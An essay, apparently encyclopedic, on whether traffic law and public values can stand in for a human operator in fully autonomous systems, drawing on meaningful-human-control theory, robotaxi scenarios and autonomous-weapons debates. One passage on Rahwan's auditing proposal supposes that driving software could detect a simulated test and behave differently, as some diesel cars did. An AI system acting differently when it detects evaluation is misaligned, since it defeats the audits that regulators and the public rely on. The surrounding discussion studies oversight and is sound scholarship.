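# Whether Obeying Laws and Public Values Can Replace Operator Control in Fully Autonomous Systems

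## What meaningful human control requires, and the case of a vehicle with no operator

Meaningful human control is control that keeps a system's behaviour responsive to human reasons and keeps some human responsible for it. Campaigners and diplomats first used the term for weapons, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) writes that the concept is meant to specify the control needed to avoid responsibility gaps, which are cases where a system does harm and no human can fairly be held responsible.

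The idea of meaningful human control is easiest to apply when a machine has an operator, a person who drives, directs or supervises it while it runs. A fully autonomous system does its task without one. Driverless taxis on public roads come close to this today, though remote staff still help them. Society might still control a car with no operator, so long as the car reliably follows traffic law and the values that the public expects drivers to honour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out the theory this view builds on in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from an argument about weapons.

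### Why a human in the loop was not enough

In the early 2010s, governments began to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to name what it thought such weapons put at risk. In a background paper for a UN meeting in Geneva, Article 36 (2016) based its demand for such control on two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

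The word "meaningful" was a deliberate placeholder for whatever human control requires beyond pressing a button. Article 36 preferred it to "appropriate" or "sufficient" but conceded that, whichever word was used, governments would still have to work out which elements of control they require. Its own list included predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

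UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that others had dropped the words "over individual attacks" from "meaningful human control", so that the phrase could mean control over whole weapon systems or only over their critical functions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) used it in the second sense, to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets. The same ambiguity arises with cars, where control over each manoeuvre is a far stricter demand than control over how a fleet drives in general.

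Armed forces' existing answer was to keep an operator somewhere "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) explains that critics found this too loose because the operator knows only what the system displays, often has very little time, and tends to go along with whatever the machine proposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person can be present and able to influence one part of a process but have no control over the parts that matter more morally. Naming the operator as the responsible party does not help much, because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and a conviction without them would be unfair and hard to obtain.

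### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used the philosophy of free will to work out what else control requires. For this purpose, they sided with the compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Compatibilists base responsibility on the right kind of process behind an action. This matters for machines because, if responsibility instead depended on a uniquely human power to escape causation, handing a decision to a machine might seem to end responsibility for it.

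John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of that process, which they called guidance control, in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that leads to it, meaning the process of deciding, is the person's own and is "moderately reason-responsive". This second condition means that, in a broad enough range of circumstances, the mechanism would lead the person to recognize strong reasons to do otherwise and act on them. An agoraphobic who stays indoors while someone in the street needs help can fail this condition, because they see the reason to go out but the phobia keeps them from acting on it.

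Ownership deals with a different failure, such as that of a brainwashed person who may respond well to reasons, but to somebody else's. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, to own a mechanism people must have taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, cannot afterwards blame the coin. Taking responsibility requires people to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of this, and to hold both views on the basis of evidence.

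Fischer and Ravizza were concerned with a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include technology, so that an autonomous system becomes part of the process through which its designers and users act. Reason-responsiveness becomes a condition they call tracking, and ownership becomes one they call tracing.

### Tracking, and the wolf in the snow

Tracking is the condition that a system's behaviour changes with the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. A reason is a consideration for or against an action, and in this literature the word also covers intentions, plans, norms and values. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but stays where it is when only the humidity changes. Likewise, a system that tracks reasons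 must not change its behaviour in response to things that are not reasons.

The logical form comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-founded belief can still fall short of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan switches on the Wimbledon final, sees Federer win match point against Nadal, and concludes that Federer is champion. He is. But rain had interrupted play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. The fan is right by luck. Nozick therefore required, besides a true belief, that two conditionals hold for a person S and a proposition P:

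- If P were false, S would not believe P.
- If P were true, S would believe P.

The fan fails the first condition, because they would have held the same belief even if Federer had lost. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply Nozick's conditions to a system's conduct instead of to belief. The system would have to behave differently if the reason were different, and where the reason holds, it must act accordingly across a wide variety of circumstances. A weapon, for example, must detect whether children are present at a target, and must also change its conduct when what it detects alters the commander's reasons for attacking. They accept that a system that works by probabilities can qualify if it meets a reasonable threshold of reliability for its purpose.

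Their clearest illustration is a real image classifier that was trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies but responded to snow in the background instead. Its makers built in this fault on purpose to test whether people would notice it. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf, but on pictures that kept to the pattern, its answers looked just like those of a classifier that had learned to recognize wolves.

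A record of correct outputs does not establish tracking, because tracking depends on what the system would do if the reasons were different. To establish it, someone has to vary those reasons and observe how the system responds.

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) asked AI models that take in images and text whether a car stuck behind a cyclist should overtake on a road where a double solid line forbids crossing. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, all already superseded when the study appeared. When told only that they were the car's decision-maker, all three chose to stay behind in every one of 30 runs. The researchers then added 13 kinds of human reasons to the prompt, including safety, rule compliance, comfort and fairness. With these added, GPT-4.1 chose to overtake in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason step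 by step.

This is evidence that stated reasons can change a decision. It does not show which reason made the difference, because the researchers always supplied all 13 together. A further round of tests, with an oncoming car in the scene, gave more mixed results. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the decisions and calculated the chance of overtaking as they changed one circumstance at a time.

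| Change from the baseline | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None (1.7 seconds to a collision with the oncoming car) | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to a collision | 74.3% |
| A vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| A passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

A larger safety margin made overtaking more likely, as it should. The hurried passenger had the opposite effect to the one Suryana and colleagues expected. The last row is the most troubling for a claim of tracking, because the permitted length of an explanation shouldn't affect whether a vehicle stays behind a cyclist. Explanation length plays much the same role here as the snow did in the wolf example.

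The definition requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons to be those of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers, and the system need not always follow its operator's. The dispute over driverless cars is largely about this allowance. Their account also separates control from goodness. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon, and is culpable for that reason. The definition is still not morally neutral, because it refers to *relevant* reasons. Two people who accept the theory can disagree about whether the same car meets the definition because they disagree about what the car should respond to.

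### Tracing

Tracing requires that at least one human who designs, deploys or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. In an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a supervisor of an automated vehicle who does not know the traffic rules would not meet this condition.

The same person has to meet both parts. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Between them they have all the necessary understanding, but there is still a responsibility gap. The main positions differ on how tracing works when the people concerned are far from the machine.

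### The people around a driverless car

An operator need not sit in the vehicle. Someone who steers it over a video link is an operator, and so is someone who watches it continuously, ready to take over. A remote assistant, who responds to queries from the vehicle or suggests a path but does not drive, is not an operator. Neither is a passenger who only names a destination. The developer is the company, including its engineers, that designs, tests and updates the driving software. A regulator is a public body that sets or enforces the rules under which vehicles may use the road.

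All of these people may have reasons that a car could track, and some of those reasons bear on its behaviour more directly than others. Mecacci and colleagues call this directness proximity. Wanting to get home is a distal reason, because many different journeys would satisfy it, while wanting to take a particular route is more proximal. Their model of a zebra crossing arranges the people involved in layers, with the road authority at the top, followed by the manufacturer, the driver or other vehicle user, and finally pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) likewise describes how government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver may share control over automated driving, with some designs more responsive to the driver and others to manufacturers, regulators or government.

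In an ordinary car, the driver decides whatever the upper layers leave open, such as which speed to drive at within the range the law permits.

### An empty robotaxi and a stopped van

A driverless robotaxi has dropped off a customer and is driving empty to the area where the company's software predicts the next one will be. It turns into a two-way street with a solid centre line, where a delivery van has stopped in the robotaxi's lane. The oncoming lane is clear for the moment. The robotaxi can wait, cross the line to pass the van, or send a question to a remote assistant.

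The case adapts a scenario from *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), which had a slow cyclist in place of the van, double solid lines, and a passenger on the way to an important meeting. The researchers presented it to 18 specialists in automated driving, sorted the reasons they gave for a vehicle's behaviour, and noted whose they were: lawmakers', designers', occupants', other road users' or the general public's. When the car is empty, there are no occupants' reasons, such as reaching a meeting or staying comfortable. The car can still be guided by the law on crossing the painted line, public values such as safety, courtesy and the free flow of traffic, and the choices that the developer built into the software. The company wants its car to reach the next customer, but that is a standing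 commercial aim that takes effect through the design, and nobody aboard has any intention about this van.

If the robotaxi waits, an observer learns little about why. One car might wait because of the solid line, and another because its software treats every large white object as a wall. The two behave identically on this street, but only the first would pass the van if the line were broken, and only the second would pass if the van were blue. Whether the robotaxi meets the tracking condition depends on which of these cars it is.

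Suppose instead that the robotaxi crosses the solid line. A court can ask a human driver who did this to explain why, and Mecacci and colleagues say that readiness to explain can help make breaking a traffic rule acceptable. The robotaxi is empty, so nobody in it weighed the decision as it crossed, and any weighing was done earlier and elsewhere by people who had never seen the van.

The substitution claim is that a system with no operator can be under meaningful human control because it tracks societal and regulatory reasons, which people express in laws, official rules, shared customs and public values. Some opponents hold that control requires a human who is present during operation and can judge the situation and step in. Others would let a car drive alone if an identifiable person understands it and must answer for what it does. The rest drop human control as the standard and ask only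 whether the car poses an acceptable risk to other people.

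## The view that laws and public values can take the operator's place

The argument for the substitution claim has five premises:

1. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets both the tracking and the tracing condition.
2. The reasons it tracks must be human, but they need not be an operator's.
3. Laws, official rules, shared customs and public values express the reasons of legislators, regulators and society, and these are the relevant reasons for a vehicle that nobody is driving.
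4. A system with no operator can track these reasons reliably.
5. At least one person who designs or deploys the system understands what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it.

If all five premises are true, a system with no operator can be under meaningful human control. The substitution claim is only about tracking, but the argument fails without premise 5. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system is outside meaningful human control if no human properly understands and endorses what it does, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it may be. A car that obeyed every traffic law but that its own engineers could not understand would fail this condition.

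People who want a human present during operation reject premise 1, because they think control takes more than tracking and tracing. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, require humans to act as a fail-safe, to attract accountability and to exercise moral agency. A designer who is absent during operation cannot act as the fail-safe. People who want someone to answer for the system doubt premise 5, and they do not accept good tracking as a substitute for that accountability. People who would judge a driverless car by its risk to others can accept all five premises, but they deny the further assumption that such a car ought to be under meaningful human control.

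### Two passages from 2018

Premise 2 comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who write that a system need not track the reasons of its operator or deployer "under all circumstances", as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others along the chain, from designers to policy-makers.

On a cautious reading, this sentence describes a system that has an operator and sometimes overrides them, as when a car prevents its driver from exceeding the speed limit. The substitution claim needs a bolder reading, in which the operator's reasons may be missing altogether. That reading fits the rest of the theory. The definition of tracking does not mention an operator, a designer alone can meet the tracing condition, and the two philosophers say elsewhere in the paper that a person in control need not be close to the action in space or time. But it goes beyond the sentence itself, which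 describes a system that has an operator and fails to follow them in some circumstances.

Their remarks on driving come closer to premise 3. They write that an automated driving system must be able to always comply with all the traffic rules that society sets through the public authority, and sometimes with unwritten conventions too. It need not follow an individual driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of those norms. So even in a car with a driver, public reasons can outrank the driver's. Read strictly, this requirement seems to count against a robotaxi that crosses a solid line to pass a stopped van. However, they require the ability to comply, which a car could have without always using it.

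Premise 1 is harder to find. The 2018 paper calls tracking the "first necessary condition" of meaningful human control and tracing the second. Meeting a necessary condition doesn't show that a system is under such control. A driving licence is necessary for driving legally, for example, but a licensed driver without insurance is still driving illegally. If tracking and tracing are only necessary, a driverless car could meet both conditions and still lack something that control requires, such as a person who can step in.

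The paper's phrase "necessary but not sufficient" refers to the point that a system under control need not be a good one, not to whether tracking and tracing guarantee control. Four years later, in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that they do. On this assumption, an automated driving system is under meaningful human control if it acts in accordance with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and if any possibly dangerous event can be traced to a suitably capable human. Someone who believes that control also requires a human on the spot has no reason to share this assumption.

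They add that such control comes in degrees. This makes the conclusion easier to defend but less interesting, since few people would deny that lawmakers have *some* control over a car that obeys the law. The dispute is then about whether lawmakers have enough control.

Under the tracing condition, a person can also have control over a manoeuvre they never witnessed. The condition draws on an idea common in work on moral responsibility. A drunk driver who crashes may be too impaired to meet the usual conditions for responsibility, but they are still responsible because they chose to drink when they knew they would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's earlier and later actions to those of several people and a machine. For a robotaxi, the earlier choice would be an engineer's decision to write the software in a certain way, or a manager's decision to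 put the vehicle on the road.

They acknowledge that the extension has limits. They partly agree with Roorda's argument that correct military targeting procedures can preserve control without a human at the moment of attack, but object that existing rules may not be enough, because the commander who follows them may not understand the weapon. They consider a legal system a necessary part of control, but it does not make premise 5 true by itself.

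### From the driver outward to society

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, go further than the 2018 paper. They write that designers, policy-makers and "the society as a whole" can "in principle" control a vehicle without driving or supervising it, provided that it responds to their relevant intentions and plans. They also say that a company, a society or a state can be a controller, but this idea depends on the philosophical literature on collective intentions, which they set aside.

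Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write about cars that a person can either drive or hand over to an autopilot, and their best argument comes from a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla on autopilot failed to recognize a lorry crossing the road, and its driver, who was supposed to be watching, did not brake. In one sense the driver had control throughout, because the car would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that intention. It did not detect the lorry, and it did not slow down and pull over when he ignored its repeated warnings to stay alert. A more capable car would have served the driver's own reasons better, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control.

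This is a good argument against measuring control by whether a person is at the wheel. It is a weaker argument for removing the person, because the reasons the Tesla failed to respond to were still its driver's, along with other road users' wish not to be hit.

The two philosophers bring in everyone else's reasons by placing reasons on a scale of proximity, from a driver's intention to brake at the proximal end to society's norms and values at the distal end. The scale extends John Michon's model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into operational tasks such as steering, tactical tasks such as manoeuvring, and strategic tasks such as planning a trip. It also draws on Joseph Raz's view that a norm can be a reason for action because, like a plan, it coordinates and structures more proximal intentions.

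Their criticism of Michon creates a difficulty for the substitution claim. They object that his model demands too little, since a person might count as in control of a car merely because it carries out their general plan. People would then hold "very loose reins" over processes they do not really understand. A society that sets traffic rules controls the car even more loosely than a passenger who has chosen a destination. If the passenger's plan is not enough for control, the public's values are not enough either, unless the car tracks them in detail and somebody understands how it does so. A defender of the claim can accept this, but the claim then depends heavily on premises 4 and 5.

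Premise 4 may require less than perfection, however. The 2022 paper reports preliminary results in which human drivers did not always behave as they intended, and raises the question of why an automated system should have to meet a condition that people do not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also suggest making the task easier. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians might still be under meaningful human control if road designers gave it a separate lane, where it would never meet them.

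### Two rules and an empty car

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio then give an example of how a car might use the scale. It would follow two rules:

- Rule out every reason that conflicts with a more distal one, and no others.
- Of the reasons that pass this test, act on the most proximal.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the rules with two hypothetical drivers. Lucy is driving home manually in thick fog and does not see a wrecked car in her lane. Her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her more distal plan to get home safely, so the car swerves for her. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot and would rather not stop. The legal duty to help accident victims is more distal than his plan to go home, so the car disables his controls, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. They do not advocate this particular policy, and note that other rules could favour proximal reasons and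 give drivers more freedom.

In both stories, a person supplies a proximal intention and something more distal vetoes it. The rules work well as a filter on what Lucy and John want, but the empty robotaxi behind the delivery van has no person to supply a proximal intention. The table compares the robotaxi with a car whose driver wants to pass the van. The oncoming lane is clear in every case.

| Situation | Most proximal reason that passes the first rule | What the rules settle |
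|---|---|---|
| Driver aboard, broken line | The driver's intention to pass | The car passes |
| Driver aboard, solid line | The driver's plan to get home | The car does not cross |
| Empty robotaxi, broken line | The traffic rule, which permits passing | Nothing: the car may pass or wait |
| Empty robotaxi, solid line | The traffic rule, which forbids crossing | The car does not cross, but it may wait or ask for help |

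With nobody aboard, the traffic rule is the most immediate reason left for what the car does, but it mostly limits what the car may do, so the remaining choices fall to the planner, the part of the driving software that chooses a path and a speed. The planner has to determine whether to pass now or in ten seconds, how much room to leave, and how long to wait before calling a remote assistant. Its designers settled how it makes those choices before the car reached this street.

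Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rightly remark that taxi passengers carry out their plan to get somewhere without forming intentions about the route or the speed, but the driver forms those intentions for them. Somebody or something has to fill the driver's role, because the more complex, distal reasons on the scale affect a system's behaviour only through more proximal ones. In an empty robotaxi, public reasons can affect the car's behaviour only through the planner.

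One could try to fill the operator's place with the company's wish to reach its next customer. This wish is more proximal than the law, and where a broken line permits passing, it need not conflict with any more distal reason, so under the rules the car should pass. The company's commercial interest would then determine whatever the law leaves open. This may be acceptable, as it is when a human taxi driver hurries to the next fare, but it is hard to describe as control by public values.

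A better reply is that designers' choices are themselves proximal reasons, only formed earlier. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for delay in their example of someone on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars away from a crater. The vehicle responds about 14 minutes later, yet the intention is as proximal as any. Perhaps an engineer's instruction to leave a metre of clearance is proximal in the same way, with a delay of a year. But the person steering has a particular crater in mind, whereas the engineer decided about stopped vehicles in general and never considered this van, its position or the clear lane beside it. Because proximity on the scale depends on how specific a reason is as well as on timing, the engineer's reason is less proximal.

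The rules also need an agreed order among the public's own reasons. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, places society as more distal than government and regulators. Suppose society values the free flow of traffic, and this ordering makes that value more distal than the rule about solid lines. The two conflict while the van blocks the lane, and under the algorithm's first rule the car must then disregard the traffic rule. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can't have wanted this result, since they say their algorithm gives priority to societal rules and regulations. To avoid it, they would have to rank laws above competing values or treat some values, such as safety, differently from others.

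None of this refutes the substitution claim, because the 2018 list of people whose reasons may count includes designers. But the developer has now taken the operator's place, choosing the manoeuvre within limits set by laws and public values.

### How public values might reach the designers

If the developer makes the choice, the claim depends on whether public values shape what the developer does. Rahwan (2017) proposes a way to bring this about in *Society-in-the-Loop*. He observes that having a human operator supervise an automated system suits goals that nobody disputes, such as landing a plane safely. But software that drives millions of cars may divide risk between passengers and pedestrians, and people disagree about how to do that. Rahwan therefore calls for an algorithmic social contract, in which society settles which values the system should serve and who bears the burdens, and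 then checks that the system complies.

An operator would be the wrong person to make certain decisions, even if one were present. This gives the substitution claim some support that the theory of tracking does not. Speed limits, for example, are better set by regulators than by each driver on their own street. Regulators balance safety against people's wish to get home quickly, and they adjust the limits as they learn. Rahwan warns that the trade-offs inside driving software may be much harder to identify than a speed limit, because engineers have many more ways to make them and because software that learns can change them without anyone intending it.

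Rahwan surveys several methods for finding out what the public wants. He and his colleagues had built an online survey about the dilemmas of driverless cars and had collected more than 30 million decisions. Another method, which Derek Leben proposed and based on John Rawls's work, is to work out what rational people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. This leads to the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To check compliance, Rahwan suggests that auditors test driving software in simulated traffic to see whether it shifts risk onto pedestrians or cyclists. He adds that the software might detect the simulation and behave differently, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests, so auditors would also have to monitor cars on real roads.

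Rahwan, however, only partly supports the substitution claim. He sums up his proposal as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society in the loop and HITL for human in the loop, so society is added to the human rather than replacing them. He gives the human two functions, to catch and correct misbehaviour and to be accountable for it. He says that someone in a "much slower loop" can be accountable, such as the programmers who develop an autonomous vehicle over several years. Those programmers can also correct a fault before the vehicle's next journey, but not during the current one.

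He also says that society in the loop works on the timescale of public feedback on regulations and legislation, not of frequent small decisions. Society could therefore decide that driverless cars should not block a lane for more than a minute, but not what to do about the van.

The debate on weapons offers a more definite division of labour, between two levels of control. At the operational level, a military organization plans a mission and sets its limits. At the design level, engineers make the weapon responsive to the planners' reasons and ensure that people can understand it and answer for it. In one example, a pilot bombs a military compound at night, in cloud and heavy rain. Specialists have already chosen the target, estimated the harm to civilians and selected a satellite-guided bomb. The pilot, who cannot see the compound, flies to the release area, relies on the onboard systems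 and authorizes the release when the computer suggests it. Other people have already made most of the important judgements, so replacing the pilot with a machine might remove less human control than it seems to.

On this account, planning and design are both necessary. A badly understood weapon remains opaque to commanders even when they plan well, and a well-designed weapon still needs planners who know what it is for. For a robotaxi, planning would correspond to traffic law and the limits on where and when the fleet may run, and design to the driving software.

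The comparison also exposes a weakness, because the night strike involves a fixed target that specialists have studied in advance, while weapons on the ground meet changing situations even inside an approved area. Planning may not be enough there, and more depends on the weapon's design. City driving is much closer to the ground weapon, since planners can approve the street without anyone having studied the van.

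### Control without operational control

More recent work accepts that control does not need an operator. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the theory preserves responsibility and accountability even when no human operator has any specific form of operational control, and they explicitly include fully autonomous machines. They leave open whether the people whose reasons the system tracks are the same people who satisfy the tracing condition.

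The substitution claim depends on the theory allowing one party to supply the reasons behind a car's behavior and another to answer for the result. In an ordinary car, the driver does both. In a driverless one, legislators and the public would supply the reasons, and an engineer or manager would answer for the result. The engineer would need to understand a lot to answer for how the car applies rules that other people wrote, especially since the legislators who wrote them may have no idea how the car works.

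Calvert and colleagues devised a way to score how well a system meets the tracing condition, which the 2022 paper describes. Assessors rate everyone involved on four aspects in turn: who exerts operational control, how far humans are involved, how well they understand the system, and how well they understand their own moral responsibility for it. They take the highest human score for each aspect and carry forward the lowest result so far. A trial on a car with both manual and automated modes gave 5, 4, 2 and 2 out of 5, for a final score of 2. This is a poor result for premise 5, even though the car had a driver.

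The method may even produce scores that are too high. It takes the highest score for each aspect separately, so the score for technical understanding could come from one person and the score for sense of responsibility from another. The tracing condition requires the same person to have both, so a driverless car could score well and still have a responsibility gap.

Calvert uses the concept of meaningful human control to describe how people can control an autonomous system even when they are not in operational control. In his framework, society acts on the machine indirectly, by pressing governments, regulators, designers and users to change the rules, the software or the training. He notes that this pressure often needs a trigger, such as how the system has performed on the road. So society may exert control mainly after something has gone wrong, through the next update.

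Calvert relies on society but also keeps a remote controller or supervisor closely connected to the machine. He recommends adding a backup in case control fails (redundancy), which he says the theory has so far lacked. He also concedes that tracking is harder than tracing to capture in his framework, and that people would have to define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system. His framework shows where public reasons could enter, but it doesn't show that any car tracks them, which premise 4 requires.

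In *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper for policy-makers and manufacturers, Calvert, Johnsen and George say that the reasons designers build into a car will "largely reflect" what society and regulators find acceptable. This is plausible where the law is clear and a regulator checks compliance. It is less obvious for a choice such as how long to wait behind a van, which the public may never have considered.

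They also discuss a case almost identical to the robotaxi's. Double-parked cars block an automated vehicle, which could get past only by crossing a solid central line. Its safety settings stop it from crossing on its own initiative. They propose that a traffic management centre give it permission to cross in that specific situation, with due regard for safety. So when the general rule gives a bad result, supporters of control without an operator bring in a human who can consider the particular street.

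*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* generalizes this. A system should track human reasons within its moral operational design domain, roughly the conditions in which it is acceptable for the system to act on its own. When it leaves that domain, control and responsibility should pass properly to human actors. A driver can take the wheel, but an empty robotaxi has nobody aboard to do so, so it must either stay within its domain or have someone who can take over remotely.

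## The view that control needs a human present during operation

Some lawyers, philosophers and campaigners argue that a system is not under meaningful human control if nobody is watching it run, however well it follows the rules. They think control requires a person who can see the situation as it unfolds and change how the system responds. They would count a remote operator with a live feed and a working override as present, but not an engineer who finished the software last year.

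The view grew out of the debate on weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute to Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, the claim that an operator must always take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. In his 2012 article *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Asaro presents this as a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has determined that this particular use is legitimate. In 2016, Human Rights Watch also asked for human control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", in a passage that Wood (2026) quotes in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*.

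The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for something less strict. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and for limits on the rest, including human supervision with a chance to intervene. In November 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, gave a speech to the UN Security Council, which the ICRC (2026) published under a title that rules out any weapon that would put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". A supervisor who watches an attack and does nothing would satisfy the ICRC's condition but perhaps not Asaro's, because supervising an attack is different from deciding on it.

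Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to serve as a fail-safe, among other roles, and let the degree of control vary with the weapon and the circumstances. Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman argued in 2025 that designers must also give operators the means to contest a system's output. Operators need access to grounds for doubting the output, and the authority and mental capacity to act on them. An operator of the wolf classifier, for example, might doubt its answer after seeing that the animal is plainly a husky, or after learning that the classifier responds to snow. This standard applies to operators who are already there, so it doesn't prove that every system needs one.

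Four arguments support the demand for presence, and people often run them together:

- Only a person who is there can weigh the particular case.
- Rules made in advance cannot exercise judgement.
- Only a person who is there can stop an error that nobody foresaw.
- The person affected has a right to a human decision.

### Weighing the particular case

How the laws of war apply to an attack depends on the circumstances at the time. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and use force only where it is necessary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a weapon able to tell civilians from combatants would also have to recognize civilians who seem to have joined an armed resistance, on a battlefield that keeps changing. They agree with Asaro that if a machine of their day started attacks unsupervised in such surroundings,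 it would be outside meaningful human control.

Their agreement depends on what machines can do, however, and no longer holds if machines improve. They accept that future weapons with a high level of autonomy could remain under control if technology and institutions advance and the weapons are operated in the right way. If the human is there only because they judge the scene better than the software does, they are no longer needed once the software judges it equally well.

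Wood gives a different reply, which doesn't assume any improvement. A grenade cannot discriminate between targets, so a soldier has to consider beforehand whether using one is acceptable in a particular building. Users of an autonomous anti-tank weapon have to make the same kind of judgment if it recognizes tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibration but can't tell them from heavy farm machinery. They can keep it away from farmland, or send it out at night, when the farmers are almost certainly indoors and the enemy's tanks are still in the field. They then make the judgment before sending the weapon out, by choosing a place and time in which the facts it cannot detect are unlikely to matter.

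This approach works by excluding risky conditions from the system's operation, and a taxi company can exclude far fewer of them. It can keep its cars out of snow or off motorways, but it can't keep them away from pedestrians, who are on the same streets as its customers. So part of the argument for having a human present when weapons operate also applies to cars.

How far this view holds depends on the time available. A robotaxi behind a stopped van can usually wait, unlike a missile in flight. If the situation needs human judgment, the car can send a question and wait a minute for the answer. That supports having someone on call, as robotaxi firms do, rather than someone watching throughout. When a child runs into the road, there is no time for judgment, and a human driver would also act on reflex.

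### What rules made in advance leave out

Asaro would object even to a machine that had perfect sensors and classified everything correctly. He reads the law of armed conflict as implicitly requiring human judgement, because he does not think principles such as proportionality are instructions a machine could carry out. A rule covers a kind of case, and part of judgement is noticing when a case only looks like one of that kind.

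Roorda argues that the judgement can come earlier. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report his view, an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control with no operator involved at the attack stage, provided that the commanders who deployed it followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. If commanders follow the procedure, they will use the weapon only in circumstances where it behaves according to their intentions and reasons. If they deploy it outside those circumstances, its behaviour traces back to their own conscious and culpable decision. Roorda sees no accountability gap in either case.

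But there is a third possibility: commanders could follow the procedure in good faith and deploy the weapon in circumstances they had every reason to think suitable, and it could still do something nobody intended. Its behaviour would not match their reasons for deploying it, but they would not be to blame for the decision. This is exactly the situation in which people want a human present.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's point about distance but not his apparent confidence that current practice is good enough for any future weapon. Here they rely on Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon:

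- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with a human-operated weapon, and whether civilians may be nearby
- whether it can comply with humanitarian law in that particular battlespace
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision
- whether the general's staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well any operators or monitors have been trained

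A procedure that requires generals to assess all this does not make them able to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people who rely on computers may come to feel less responsible for the result, a problem that no procedure solves by itself. Much of Saxon's list also concerns the time after launch. Supervision, deactivation and the training of monitors all assume that somebody may still be involved, so a careful procedure could itself conclude that a particular mission needs a human present.

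Wood has more confidence in planning. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. He thinks control belongs to the policy loop. Hardware sets some limits, since a weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building. Users add others when they set the area, time and kinds of target. Each restriction narrows what the weapon might do, until the weapon becomes an extension of its users' will. He assumes that these users act in good faith and that the weapon does not learn during deployment.

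Wood's account of control differs from the one behind the substitution claim because he denies that a system must track moral reasons to be under control. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps an office comfortable for its owner. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The thermostat did not respond to a moral reason, but Wood says it was under the owner's control all along and the owner forgot about the colleague.

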